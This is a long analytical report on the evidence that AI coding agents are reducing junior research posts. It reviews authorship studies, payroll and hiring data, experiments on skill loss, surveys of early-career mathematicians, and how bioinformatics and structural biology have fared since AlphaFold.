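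Finding a research job can also become harder without a fall in demand, if more people are looking for one. The number of employees with science and engineering PhDs at 14 US federal agencies fell by an average of 17% between December 2024 and November 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US*, which cites an analysis by the journal Science. Many of those who left retired, but some are probably now competing with new graduates for the same jobs.

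### Do papers that use AI have fewer authors?

If AI lets groups manage with fewer people, papers might list fewer authors. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in January 2026, examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Papers that used AI had 1.33 fewer authors on average. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, those who had not yet led a project. AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other papers. They had 11% fewer established scientists.

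Most of the "AI" in the study is much older than coding agents, so the study supports Nature's interviewees less strongly than it appears to. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which scientists were using decades before ChatGPT, and neural networks for analysing images. The study would miss a biologist who cleaned data with Claude Code in 2025 but didn't mention it in the abstract, yet it would count a student who spent months in 2012 writing a machine-learning program as an AI user, even though the program created work for the student.

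AI papers may also have smaller teams because they involve different work. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most in areas with plenty of data. A group that downloads a public collection of cell images doesn't need anyone to grow the cells, whether people or AI analyse the images.

Smaller teams also don't necessarily mean fewer junior people in total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't. If a group published three times as many papers with 31% fewer junior authors on each, it would have about twice as many junior authorships as before.

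The study also found that junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, 1.37 years less than those who didn't. AI may have helped them, but they may also have been more ambitious, or have worked in richer groups or faster-growing fields. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. They also left out anyone still publishing after 2022, because those careers were unfinished, so the career result can't reflect the effect of coding agents.

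The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, estimated that the decline then slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The trend shifted upwards by about 1.7 percentage points a year in computer science, mathematics and psychology, so a share that had been falling by 1 point a year would start rising by 0.7 points a year. The trend changed almost not at all in chemistry and physics, where many projects need people to run instruments.

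We would expect this if AI had replaced co-authors who write code or analyse data. The newer single-author papers also moved slightly towards computational topics. But the timing is a problem for this explanation because, as Matsui acknowledges, most papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT came out. A missing co-author could also be a senior colleague rather than a student, and a single-author paper may still involve several research assistants, named only in the acknowledgements.

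AI may have reduced the number of authors per paper by helping with English rather than with code. In PLOS ONE, papers had about 6.6 authors in 2022 whether or not the first author was a native English speaker. By 2025, the number had fallen only for papers with non-native first authors, according to *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026). Help with code should affect both groups, while help with English would mostly affect non-native speakers. Some scientists may have stopped inviting co-authors who used to correct the writing.

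In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI-written text in 144,930 papers from PLOS and Nature journals. Papers with more of these signs had smaller teams with less research experience on average, although the evidence for smaller teams was weaker in the Nature journals. If AI had mainly replaced junior people, the remaining authors should have been more experienced, but the lower experience may simply reflect younger scientists using AI more when they write.

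Social scientists whose papers showed signs of AI writing published more papers alone from 2024 onwards, but also worked with more co-authors in a year, according to *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025). A researcher who writes one extra paper alone and another with two new colleagues would fit both results, so a rise in single-author papers is weak evidence that researchers need fewer people.

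### Young workers in the wider economy

Payroll records measure employment much more directly than author lists do, but most of the people in them work outside research. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a US payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do or speed up, so an exposed occupation hasn't necessarily lost any jobs.

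Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

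The gap grew because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Nature's interviewees described something similar, with groups creating fewer posts rather than dismissing anyone. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used the AI model Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they used it more to assist their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

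In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues name several weaknesses in their result, including that the most exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so the end of the boom can't explain them.

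Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. AI may be good at exactly what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have harmed young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. The question matters for research groups because almost everybody who codes in one has a degree or is studying for one.

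The result is also much weaker in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP payroll sample but only 2.2 in the survey, where the true figure could easily be zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the authors' summary, reports that the two sources differ most in education, health care and public administration. Those sectors include universities and hospitals, so the payroll result is least certain where many researchers work.

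But the gap has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 by the same measure. AI improved a great deal over that year, while interest rates had already peaked and the pandemic was long over.

A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), found a similar decline in government records, which aren't limited to one payroll company's clients. It grouped jobs into cells by industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas. In the fifth of cells most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the 10 quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments. Employment in this age group was stable in less exposed industries.

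Most of the fall came from a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against the number of workers, which had shrunk. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 20 a year, its rate is 20%. If it shrinks to 80 and hires 16, its rate is still 20%, but four fewer people get jobs.

Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, which makes it harder to believe that AI caused the whole decline. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within a few months. Some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the paper also reports signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

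### Companies that spend the most on AI

Occupation figures don't show which companies use AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) addresses this with two sources of data on 21,559 US companies: payment records from Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, and employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles.

Kharazian and colleagues counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then ranked adopters by spending per employee and compared each one with similar companies that adopted AI later. Over the next two years, the third of adopters that spent the most increased their total headcount by about 10%, their entry-level headcount by 12% and their number of scientists by about 5%. The other two-thirds had no significant change in total or entry-level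 headcount.

This is good evidence that a company can use AI heavily and still hire juniors. But the heaviest spenders were small, averaging 27 employees, compared with 193 at the other adopters. Before adopting AI, they employed only 5% to 6% of the people working for adopters in the study. If the other adopters had stopped hiring juniors, there would be far fewer junior jobs in total.

The heavy spenders may also have been about to grow anyway. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in March, subscribes to several coding agents in April and hires ten people by December. The money caused both the AI spending and the hiring, but the study would count the company as one that grew after adopting AI. Comparing it with later adopters helps only if their headcounts were following the same trend beforehand. In two of the 11 earlier months that Kharazian and colleagues tested, entry-level headcount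 at the heavy spenders already differed from the comparison group's. The tests found no such difference for scientists.

The study doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample includes only companies with continuous records since January 2021, few of which have under 10 employees. Small companies that use a lot of AI could be hiring young people while larger companies hire fewer.

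### Did the fall start before ChatGPT?

A Brookings review concluded that the evidence on AI and employment was inconclusive, and that claims of harm to particular groups were premature. One study it covers, by Iscenko and Millet, found that vacancies fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Another study in the review, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

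Iscenko and Millet think higher interest rates explain the timing better. US rates began to rise in March 2022. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and discourage investors from backing companies that won't make a profit for years, and many such companies employ programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation had been to interest rates in the past, and the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work. *You're (not) Hired* estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

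Remote work is another possible cause. Many exposed jobs are easy to do from home, and companies may hire fewer beginners if they are hard to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. In the ADP records, a similar adjustment reduced the gap only from 18 to 15 percentage points. The two teams used different data, and nobody has yet fully explained why their results differ.

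Brookings also warns against relying on what companies say about AI. A chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit hiring too many people after the pandemic. Some PIs may have a similar motive, since saying that an AI agent does the work is more comfortable than saying that a grant application failed, though Nanshu Lu mentioned uncertain funding as well as AI.

### The evidence from translators

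The employment effect of machine translation is easier to identify. In VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared areas of the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate after its mobile app launched. Translators' employment fell in the areas with higher use. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell as machine translation improved.

This is much better evidence than Liu's report that a translators' association was losing members. Translators everywhere faced the same interest rates and national economy, so neither can easily explain why employment fell more in some areas than in others. The areas could still have differed in other ways. For example, a city with many recent immigrants might use the app more and also have an unusual market for translators.

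The study shows that software can reduce employment in a skilled occupation even when its output is imperfect. But the effect on translators is a poor guide to the size of any effect on research groups.

### How to separate AI from the other causes

Coding agents spread among researchers in 2025 and early 2026, while the US government cut research funding and universities froze hiring. Any of the three could explain a fall in research posts over that period. But they should affect different people, and some of the effects should have begun earlier than others.

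| Possible cause | Where posts should fall most | When the fall should begin |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Coding and data analysis, in every country where groups use agents | 2025 |
| US federal funding cuts | All posts that federal grants pay for, including in wet labs | 2025 |
| University hiring freezes | Posts that universities pay for, including professors | Mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| US visa restrictions | International students and postdocs | 2025 |
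| Higher interest rates | Companies that depend on loans or investors | 2022 |
| Remote work | Junior jobs that people can do from home | 2020 |

Interest rates and remote work affect a university group less than a company. A research group's grant doesn't shrink when rates rise, and most PhD students still work near their supervisor. Both factors could matter indirectly, because a PhD graduate who can't find a job at a technology company may stay on as a postdoc.

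The simplest test would compare computational groups with wet labs that depend on the same funder. Suppose wet labs cut junior posts by 15% and computational groups by 25%. The funding cuts would explain about 15 points of the second figure, leaving 10 that could be due to AI. This estimate holds only if the funder treated both kinds of group alike. A second comparison, among groups whose grants were secure throughout, could check it, because any difference there would be more likely to come from AI.

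Another test would use countries that had coding agents but no comparable cuts in research funding. If computational groups there also reduced their junior posts while wet labs did not, US politics would be a very unlikely cause. Job adverts would be a good source because they appear sooner than official counts and usually list the skills required. A researcher could calculate the share of research adverts in each field and country that are for posts consisting mostly of programming and data analysis.

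Comparing groups that use agents with groups that don't would be less reliable, because the groups that adopt first may be richer or growing faster, like the start-ups in the Ramp study. A lottery avoids this problem, and Anthropic could ask each group in its randomised experiment with Claude Code how many students, postdocs and assistants it employs. The follow-up would have to last several years, because a PI who needs fewer students usually has to wait for the current ones to graduate.

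## What do students and early-career researchers stand to lose?

If an AI agent does the coding and analysis, a PhD student who keeps a place in a research group can still lose much of the training that used to come with it. Experiments on programmers and school pupils suggest that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, though nobody seems to have tested this on PhD students. Early-career researchers also worry about their prospects. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), and 69.9% of those who answered the question said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

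### What routine analysis teaches

Bioinformaticians, who analyse biological data by computer, often use a program called DESeq2 to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. The user must write a design formula listing the factors that might affect the readings. In *Fewer Rungs on the Ladder*, Turner (2026) recalls that junior analysts used to get these formulas wrong, discuss the mistakes with senior scientists, and gradually learn to sense when a result was wrong.

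Suppose a lab measures one gene's activity in four tumour samples and four healthy ones. It processes three of the tumours and one healthy sample in March, and the rest in June. The gene is equally active in all eight, but the chemicals used in March raise the readings from 100 to 120, which is called a batch effect. The tumours then average 115 and the healthy samples 105, so the gene looks more active in tumours. Including the month in the formula removes this difference, because the program then in effect compares samples within the same month. If the month is left out, the program still runs normally but reports a difference that isn't there.

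A student who makes this mistake has to explain the result to somebody who asks when the lab processed the samples, and will probably ask that question first with the next data set. An agent could write either formula, and Tang warns that an AI-generated script can draw a beautiful chart without accounting for the batch effect. Tang also expects students to know that testing 20,000 genes at the usual threshold, p < 0.05, will produce about 1,000 false positives even if no gene differs. A beginner can mistake those false positives for a discovery.

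*The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by the cosmology postdoc Minas Karamanis, describes two hypothetical new PhD students, Alice and Bob. Their supervisor gives each a project that an expert could finish in a month or two, and expects it to take them a year. Alice reads the papers, writes the code and spends a lot of time confused. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, debug the code and write the article. Both publish one respectable paper, and their weekly meetings with the supervisor look the same. By the end of the year, Alice can tell when a plot looks wrong, while Bob is still a beginner without the agent.

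Karamanis thinks Bob's university has little reason to notice what Bob can't do. Hiring committees count papers, and most PhD students leave academia within a few years, so the department gets its papers and somebody else discovers the gaps in his skills. Bob is also behaving sensibly, because a student with three papers has a better chance of a good postdoc than a student with one.

Supervising AI requires the skill that Bob did not learn. In a physics project with Claude, Matthew Schwartz, who had computed similar terms by hand for many years, noticed a suspicious term in the draft. Karamanis argues that Bob would have published the error if he had been given the same draft.

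People often reply that better models will soon stop making such errors. Karamanis answers that they will only widen the range of problems on which somebody has to know what a right answer looks like. That now seems too strong for well-defined calculations like those in TheoPhysEval, where GPT-6 Astra was more reliable than some of the experts' own solutions. But it still holds for messy data, because somebody has to know how the lab handled the samples to spot a batch effect, and the files may not record that.

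### Experiments on skill loss

Researchers at Anthropic tested something close to Bob's situation, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a reprint of an article that Nature published in June 2026. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%.

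The gap was particularly clear on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which a person supervising an agent has to do. But the experiment was small and covered a single task, and it can't show whether the gap would grow or close over several years of work. The engineers could already program, so they may have lost less than a beginner would.

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes a second experiment, which compared two ways of using AI to learn a new mathematical concept. One group of high-school students had no AI, another had a tool that would solve the practice problems for them, and the third had an AI tutor that probed what they knew and filled the gaps without giving them the answers.

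Students with the problem-solving tool did better on the practice problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with the tutor did no worse on the test than students who had no AI for practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the group that learned least was doing well. A PI who judges students by their finished analyses is in the same position.

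Literature reviews may have the same problem. In another experiment that Cash and colleagues discuss, people learned about a topic using either Google or an AI system, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less, and readers rated their advice as less helpful. This is probably because the Google users had to open the links and combine the information themselves.

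Experienced people can also lose skills they already have. Specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies began using an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they started using the system, but in only 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

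This study compared two periods, not randomised groups of doctors who had AI and doctors who never did, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect. A 2018 study found something similar in accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A senior scientist who hands all data analysis to an agent could likewise become worse at catching its mistakes.

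Cash and colleagues think the damage may be limited to the skills that people hand over to AI. Basic abilities such as working memory are hard to change, even with training designed to improve them. A student who lets an agent fit every regression will probably be bad at regression, but should still be able to learn it later. However, a researcher may not have time to learn it after the PhD.

None of these experiments followed PhD students working on their own research. A direct test would be to give a random half of a department's first-year students access to coding agents for a year. All the students would then analyse, without AI, a data set containing planted errors, such as a batch effect or a few people with 99 years of schooling. The organisers would count how many students in each group noticed the errors.

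### The argument in astrophysics

In September 2025, a guest speaker at New York University's physics department ran an AI system called Denario during his talk. It generated project ideas, analysed data and wrote papers on the screen behind him. Sokol (2026) reports in *The Last Astronomers*, a feature in Science, that the speaker told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year student, thought that even Denario's best papers were not very useful. "I'm not cattle," Daunt told the astrophysicist David Hogg after the talk, as Hogg remembers it.

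The incident prompted Hogg to write a paper called *Why do we do astrophysics?*, which argues that training students is a purpose of research and not just a way to get it done. An astrophysicist should give a student a project because the student will benefit from doing it. Knowing the age of the universe a little more precisely won't save any lives, so the result isn't urgent.

This argument is weaker in medicine. If an agent could find a useful drug target a year before a student could, the delay would harm patients. Karamanis, who supports Hogg's view, accepts that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be just as valuable if AI discovered it. In such fields, the case for training students depends mostly on whether the field will need them later as scientists.

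Cecilia Garraffo, who leads a group that applies AI to astronomy at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, disagrees with Hogg's argument even for astrophysics. She thinks astronomers should use a tool if it can reach the truth faster, and she calls it somewhat narcissistic to hold back an answer so that people can feel they discovered it. But she would like AI to stop improving once it can solve hard equations, so that people would still choose the questions and work out what the answers mean.

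Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, told Sokol that he could turn many of the things he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results much faster, which he hadn't wanted to say in front of them. He wasn't sure he wanted to do this, but said that pressure to be more productive might push him that way. His temptation is useful evidence because he was among the most sceptical people in the group about AI.

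Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the centre, fears that science could disappear within 50 years if young researchers never learn to do it themselves. He also used Claude to write a textbook on general relativity in about two hours, and was checking it for errors when Sokol visited. His use of Claude may be consistent with his fear, because a postdoc who has already studied relativity can check such a book, while a first-year student would find that much harder.

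Students may also get less practice at choosing problems. *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), an essay from Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, describes scientists who use AI to try out a rough idea in minutes instead of giving it to a student for a week or a month. The student loses the chance to see how a vague idea becomes an answerable question. Supervisors can still choose to involve students, but doing so slows the project down.

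The essay also describes an ecology student who wants to know how fish move in groups around coral reefs. The software that tracks the fish works badly under water, so she spends much of her time trying to improve it. "I am an ecologist and I want to be an ecologist," she said. The essay presents this as an example of technology crowding out scientific training. But her case also supports the opposite view, because she would have more time to study the fish if a coding agent could fix the software.

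A committee report from MIT (2026) says that some instructors in a listening session were also considering using AI agents as research assistants instead of hiring students through UROP, the university's undergraduate research programme, which involves 93% of its undergraduates and 58% of its faculty. The report doesn't say how many instructors were considering this or whether any had done it. Still, the committee was studying education, not job losses, so its account gives Nature's interviewees some independent support.

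### Can students learn as much with AI?

AI could replace some of the lost practice by acting as a tutor. Tang tells students to ask AI to explain code line by line, or to quiz them on what they understand. The mathematician Pavel Etingof similarly advises beginners in *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026) to use AI "in order to know more mathematics".

There is some experimental evidence that students can use AI without learning less. High-school students with an AI tutor kept up with those who had no AI, and Cash and colleagues mention preliminary studies in which people who got feedback or examples from AI did better later, even without it. However, the school tutor was designed not to give answers, whereas a coding agent normally writes the whole script, so a student has to choose each time to use it as a tutor. MIT students told a committee that they were most tempted to let AI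 do their thinking when they feared missing a deadline, and PhD students have many deadlines.

Students could also skip some of the routine work and move to harder questions sooner. MIT's final-year software engineering projects used to be small and rather unrealistic because students had only one term. The committee says students can now use AI coding tools to build software nearly good enough for commercial use and see how different designs work in practice. A mathematician in Brandenberger and colleagues' survey reported spending less time on minor details and more on the big picture.

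The evidence for this reply is weaker because it describes what students produce, not what they learn. The Anthropic experiment shows how much the two can differ. Karamanis has noticed that the colleagues who use agents well learned to do the work themselves first and can explain every choice in the code. Martínez-Galarza also says he benefits from having learned to code and to supervise students before AI arrived. A group could ask each student to do a first analysis by hand before using agents, although nobody seems to have tested how much practice would be enough.

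A third possibility is to pay for students as trainees, whether or not a project needs their labour. MIT's committee takes this view of UROP, which it says "exists to educate", even though undergraduates can be useful to faculty. It says the university should preserve and ideally expand the programme. One surveyed mathematician makes a similar proposal for PhD students. The mathematician's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations needed by an older student, who then became a mentor for the rest of the PhD. AI could easily do those calculations now, but the mathematician thinks supervisors should still give such projects to students.

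Fellowships already work this way, but more US students in science and engineering rely on research assistantships, which usually depend on grants for which the PI has promised results. To protect those positions, funders or universities would have to pay for work that a PI could get more cheaply from AI. Another respondent compared $2,000 of AI use for a professor with a postdoc grant of $40,000 a year, and did not trust administrators to choose the postdoc.

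### What early-career researchers say

Junior researchers may find it harder to speak openly than the faculty members who talked to Nature. Sokol offered anonymity to graduate students at the Center for Astrophysics, but only one came forward. The student said their peers talked about AI all the time, but doubted it could replace them so easily.

Interviewers for the Harbingers project asked more than 60 early-career researchers over 50 questions each, but none directly about job security or employment prospects. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* therefore relies on what the researchers said about jobs while answering other questions about AI. It concludes that AI is a "double-edged sword", with huge potential but also significant challenges.

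That conclusion is too general to support or contradict Nature's claim. Somebody who never mentioned jobs may have felt secure, or may just have answered the questions. The project also used NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for analysing documents, for the first analysis of the interviews. The interviewers found its report plausible and good at identifying themes, but less good at showing differences or finding unusual cases. A postdoc who had lost a job offer because of AI would be an unusual case, and the summary might miss it. (Sorting interviews into themes is also a task that groups often give to research assistants.)

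Brandenberger and two colleagues, all graduate students in mathematics at MIT, asked about jobs much more directly. They wanted to hear from people without secure posts, and ran their survey from 17 September to 8 October 2026. Of the 268 respondents, around 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

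Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of those who answered expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent professorship, while 6.9% expected it to become easier. AI had led 81% to consider changing their career or academic plans, but only 8% had already decided to do so.

The 69.9% figure comes from a question about whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics had increased or decreased over the previous couple of months. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would count the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. The question also didn't mention AI. Most people probably had AI in mind, since the survey was about it, but cuts to science funding and threats to foreign students' visas could have affected their answers too.

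These mathematicians are also describing a fall in the supply of researchers, rather than in demand for them. If a department offers ten postdoc posts and half the likely applicants leave mathematics, it will still want to hire ten people. Employment could fall for either reason. If both happen together, a PI might leave a post unfilled because no good candidate applied, and in the employment figures that would look the same as a post replaced by AI.

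Many respondents used AI reluctantly. Of those who listed their uses, 85% used it to search the literature, 54% to prove specific results and 13% to generate complete proofs. But 54.8% of those who rated the experience said they didn't enjoy it. Of those with subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly for them themselves, and only 20% had help from an adviser or research group. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) (roughly, "Young mathematicians lose heart, MIT survey finds") reports that about 17% of respondents spent $200 a month on the top ChatGPT subscription. That comes to $2,400 a year, nearly 6% of a PhD stipend at OHSU.

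In written comments, several respondents feared that others would get ahead of them if they didn't use AI. One said that an adviser expected students to use it heavily, which left less time to learn things slowly. Another had noticed professors referring students to AI when the students wanted advice from a person. A third asked how hiring committees would recognise a good mathematician if AI could reproduce that person's papers, and pointed out that senior professors had proved their ability before AI could do this.

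Students may also lose the small results that many people start their careers with. One respondent said it was no longer possible to publish a partial solution, because somebody with AI might quickly solve the whole problem. Another said that a lab had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI, but a visiting graduate student heard about the unfinished work and privately sent the PI an AI-generated proof. Some respondents have become reluctant to discuss their work before it is finished, which could deprive them of useful criticism.

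Others said AI had helped them get stuck less often, understand papers faster or work on several projects at once. One respondent who programs a lot for research said AI had made writing code dozens or even hundreds of times more efficient, but often produced more code than they could review. Another found that AI could correct a script's syntax and completely miss that the script was calculating the wrong thing. The answers vary too much to support a single account of what young mathematicians think, and Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the comments without trying to summarise them.

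The survey has serious limits, which Brandenberger and colleagues acknowledge. It spread through department email lists, word of mouth and group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and chose not to reply. Those most upset about AI may have been most likely to answer. Coding and data analysis are also a small part of most pure mathematicians' work, so the survey provides little evidence about the jobs in Nature's claim.

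*Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, a PhD student's essay from March 2026, told others not to worry too much, but warned that this advice might soon be out of date. In May, an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, as Brandenberger and colleagues were preparing to send out their first survey, and released solutions to more than 700 other problems two days before the second survey closed. Then, in November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with Claude. The respondents might give gloomier answers now. Anton Korinek was right when he told Nature that AI would affect mathematicians within a year, a prediction that people in mathematics disputed.

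### Will bioinformatics still need beginners?

Bioinformatics is much closer than pure mathematics to the work that Nature's interviewees described. Tang read a post by someone who teaches an introductory course and had told students that entry-level jobs were gone and the field was doomed. He disagrees, and thinks AI makes the foundations more important because a bioinformatician's job is now less about writing code than about judging it. He advises students to keep going and to practise on real data.

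But Tang also says, without giving figures, that many companies have stopped advertising entry-level jobs and that one senior person with AI can now do a great deal. By contrast, a recruiter told BioSpace that most research adverts in early 2026 were for junior roles, although those adverts included wet-lab jobs. Tang learned by making mistakes in a paid job where somebody else caught them. If companies don't hire juniors now, he can't say where experienced people will come from in ten years. Claus Wilke gave Nature a similar warning.

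Wen Bin Goh and colleagues are more optimistic in their npj Digital Medicine article, *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence*. They argue that AI will move bioinformaticians to more valuable work, such as designing experiments and interpreting results. Turner, who replied in July 2026, agrees with much of this but thinks they overlook the difference between a profession and a job. If AI can't judge what a result means in biology, somebody will still have to, but we can't infer from that how many people the profession will employ.

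Turner used to lead bioinformatics teams with two kinds of staff. Analysts, often recent graduates, wrote code and ran analyses, while a smaller number of scientists, usually with PhDs, spent more time on design and interpretation. One senior scientist could direct several analysts. If AI took over all the analysts' work on a team of two scientists and ten analysts, and each scientist could direct as many projects as before, the team would still need only two scientists. It would need six times as many projects for all ten analysts to become scientists.

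Turner doesn't know how far cheaper analysis will increase the number of projects. Even if there are many more projects, he expects senior people to get a larger share of the jobs. This would be hard on students about to graduate, because they can't apply for senior jobs without the experience that junior jobs used to provide.

Companies are unlikely to solve this by themselves. Turner, a former consultant, says clients would choose a cheap firm over an equally expert one that trained young scientists but charged 2.5 times as much. He thinks universities will have to deliberately teach what analysts used to learn at work. He used to teach programming to biologists at the University of Virginia. For autumn 2026, he planned to teach genomics to data scientists instead, spending little or no time on writing code and much more on questions such as whether an apparent biological difference is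 actually a batch effect.

A course can warn students about batch effects, but it can't easily reproduce the months an analyst spent getting the formula wrong and finding out why. Turner would also like to take students to a real lab to open a freezer full of unlabelled tubes and see where some of the errors in their data begin.

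## Which research work still needs people?

The researchers who spoke to Nature thought the jobs of hands-on experimenters and senior scientists were safe for now. Later evidence mostly supports their view of experimenters. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, were still running laborious experiments years after AI could predict those shapes. The case for senior scientists is weaker than it looked in February 2026, because AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

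### Physical work in the wet lab

An automated laboratory combines robots that handle samples with software that plans experiments and records the results. Robots are good at steps that are the same every time, such as dispensing drops of liquid into a plate, moving the plate to an incubator and measuring how brightly each sample glows. They are worse at steps where the material varies. A technician lifting a fragile crystal out of a droplet adjusts to what they see, and may notice that a sample has gone cloudy even if nobody planned to measure cloudiness. According to the photo caption in Nature's article, AI-controlled robots will not replace bench scientists soon.

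*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes the many physical steps involved in working out a protein's structure. A team copies the gene for the protein, gets host cells to produce the protein, and purifies it. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the team then grows the protein into a crystal and fires X-rays at it. Software helps work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered X-rays. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000.

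Any of these steps can fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, tried to solve large numbers of structures with an optimised process. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up as structures in the public archive, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Today's robots may do better, but extra speed doesn't help much if a protein won't crystallise.

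### Experiments after AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. A year later, it had predicted more than 200 million. If AI makes experimenters redundant, structural biology should be one of the first fields where this happens.

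Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted 61,638 experimental structures that scientists deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits didn't fall after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, and leading journals kept publishing papers based on such experiments at about the same rate. More than 60% of the last deposits used data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects.

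One reason is that AI predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which AlphaFold had misplaced about 10% of the amino acids in its highest-confidence predictions. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug developer may need its shape with a drug attached. In a study at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), AlphaFold 2 and a similar program gave implausible structures for altered versions of proteins. Makhatadze, one of the study's scientists, told RPI (2026) that the main conclusion was "trust but verify".

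Hill and Stein also consider a less flattering explanation: many structural biologists have tenure and years of training in these experiments, so they may carry on even when another structure adds little. Leading journals remain interested in the work, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because other structural biologists probably review many of the papers.

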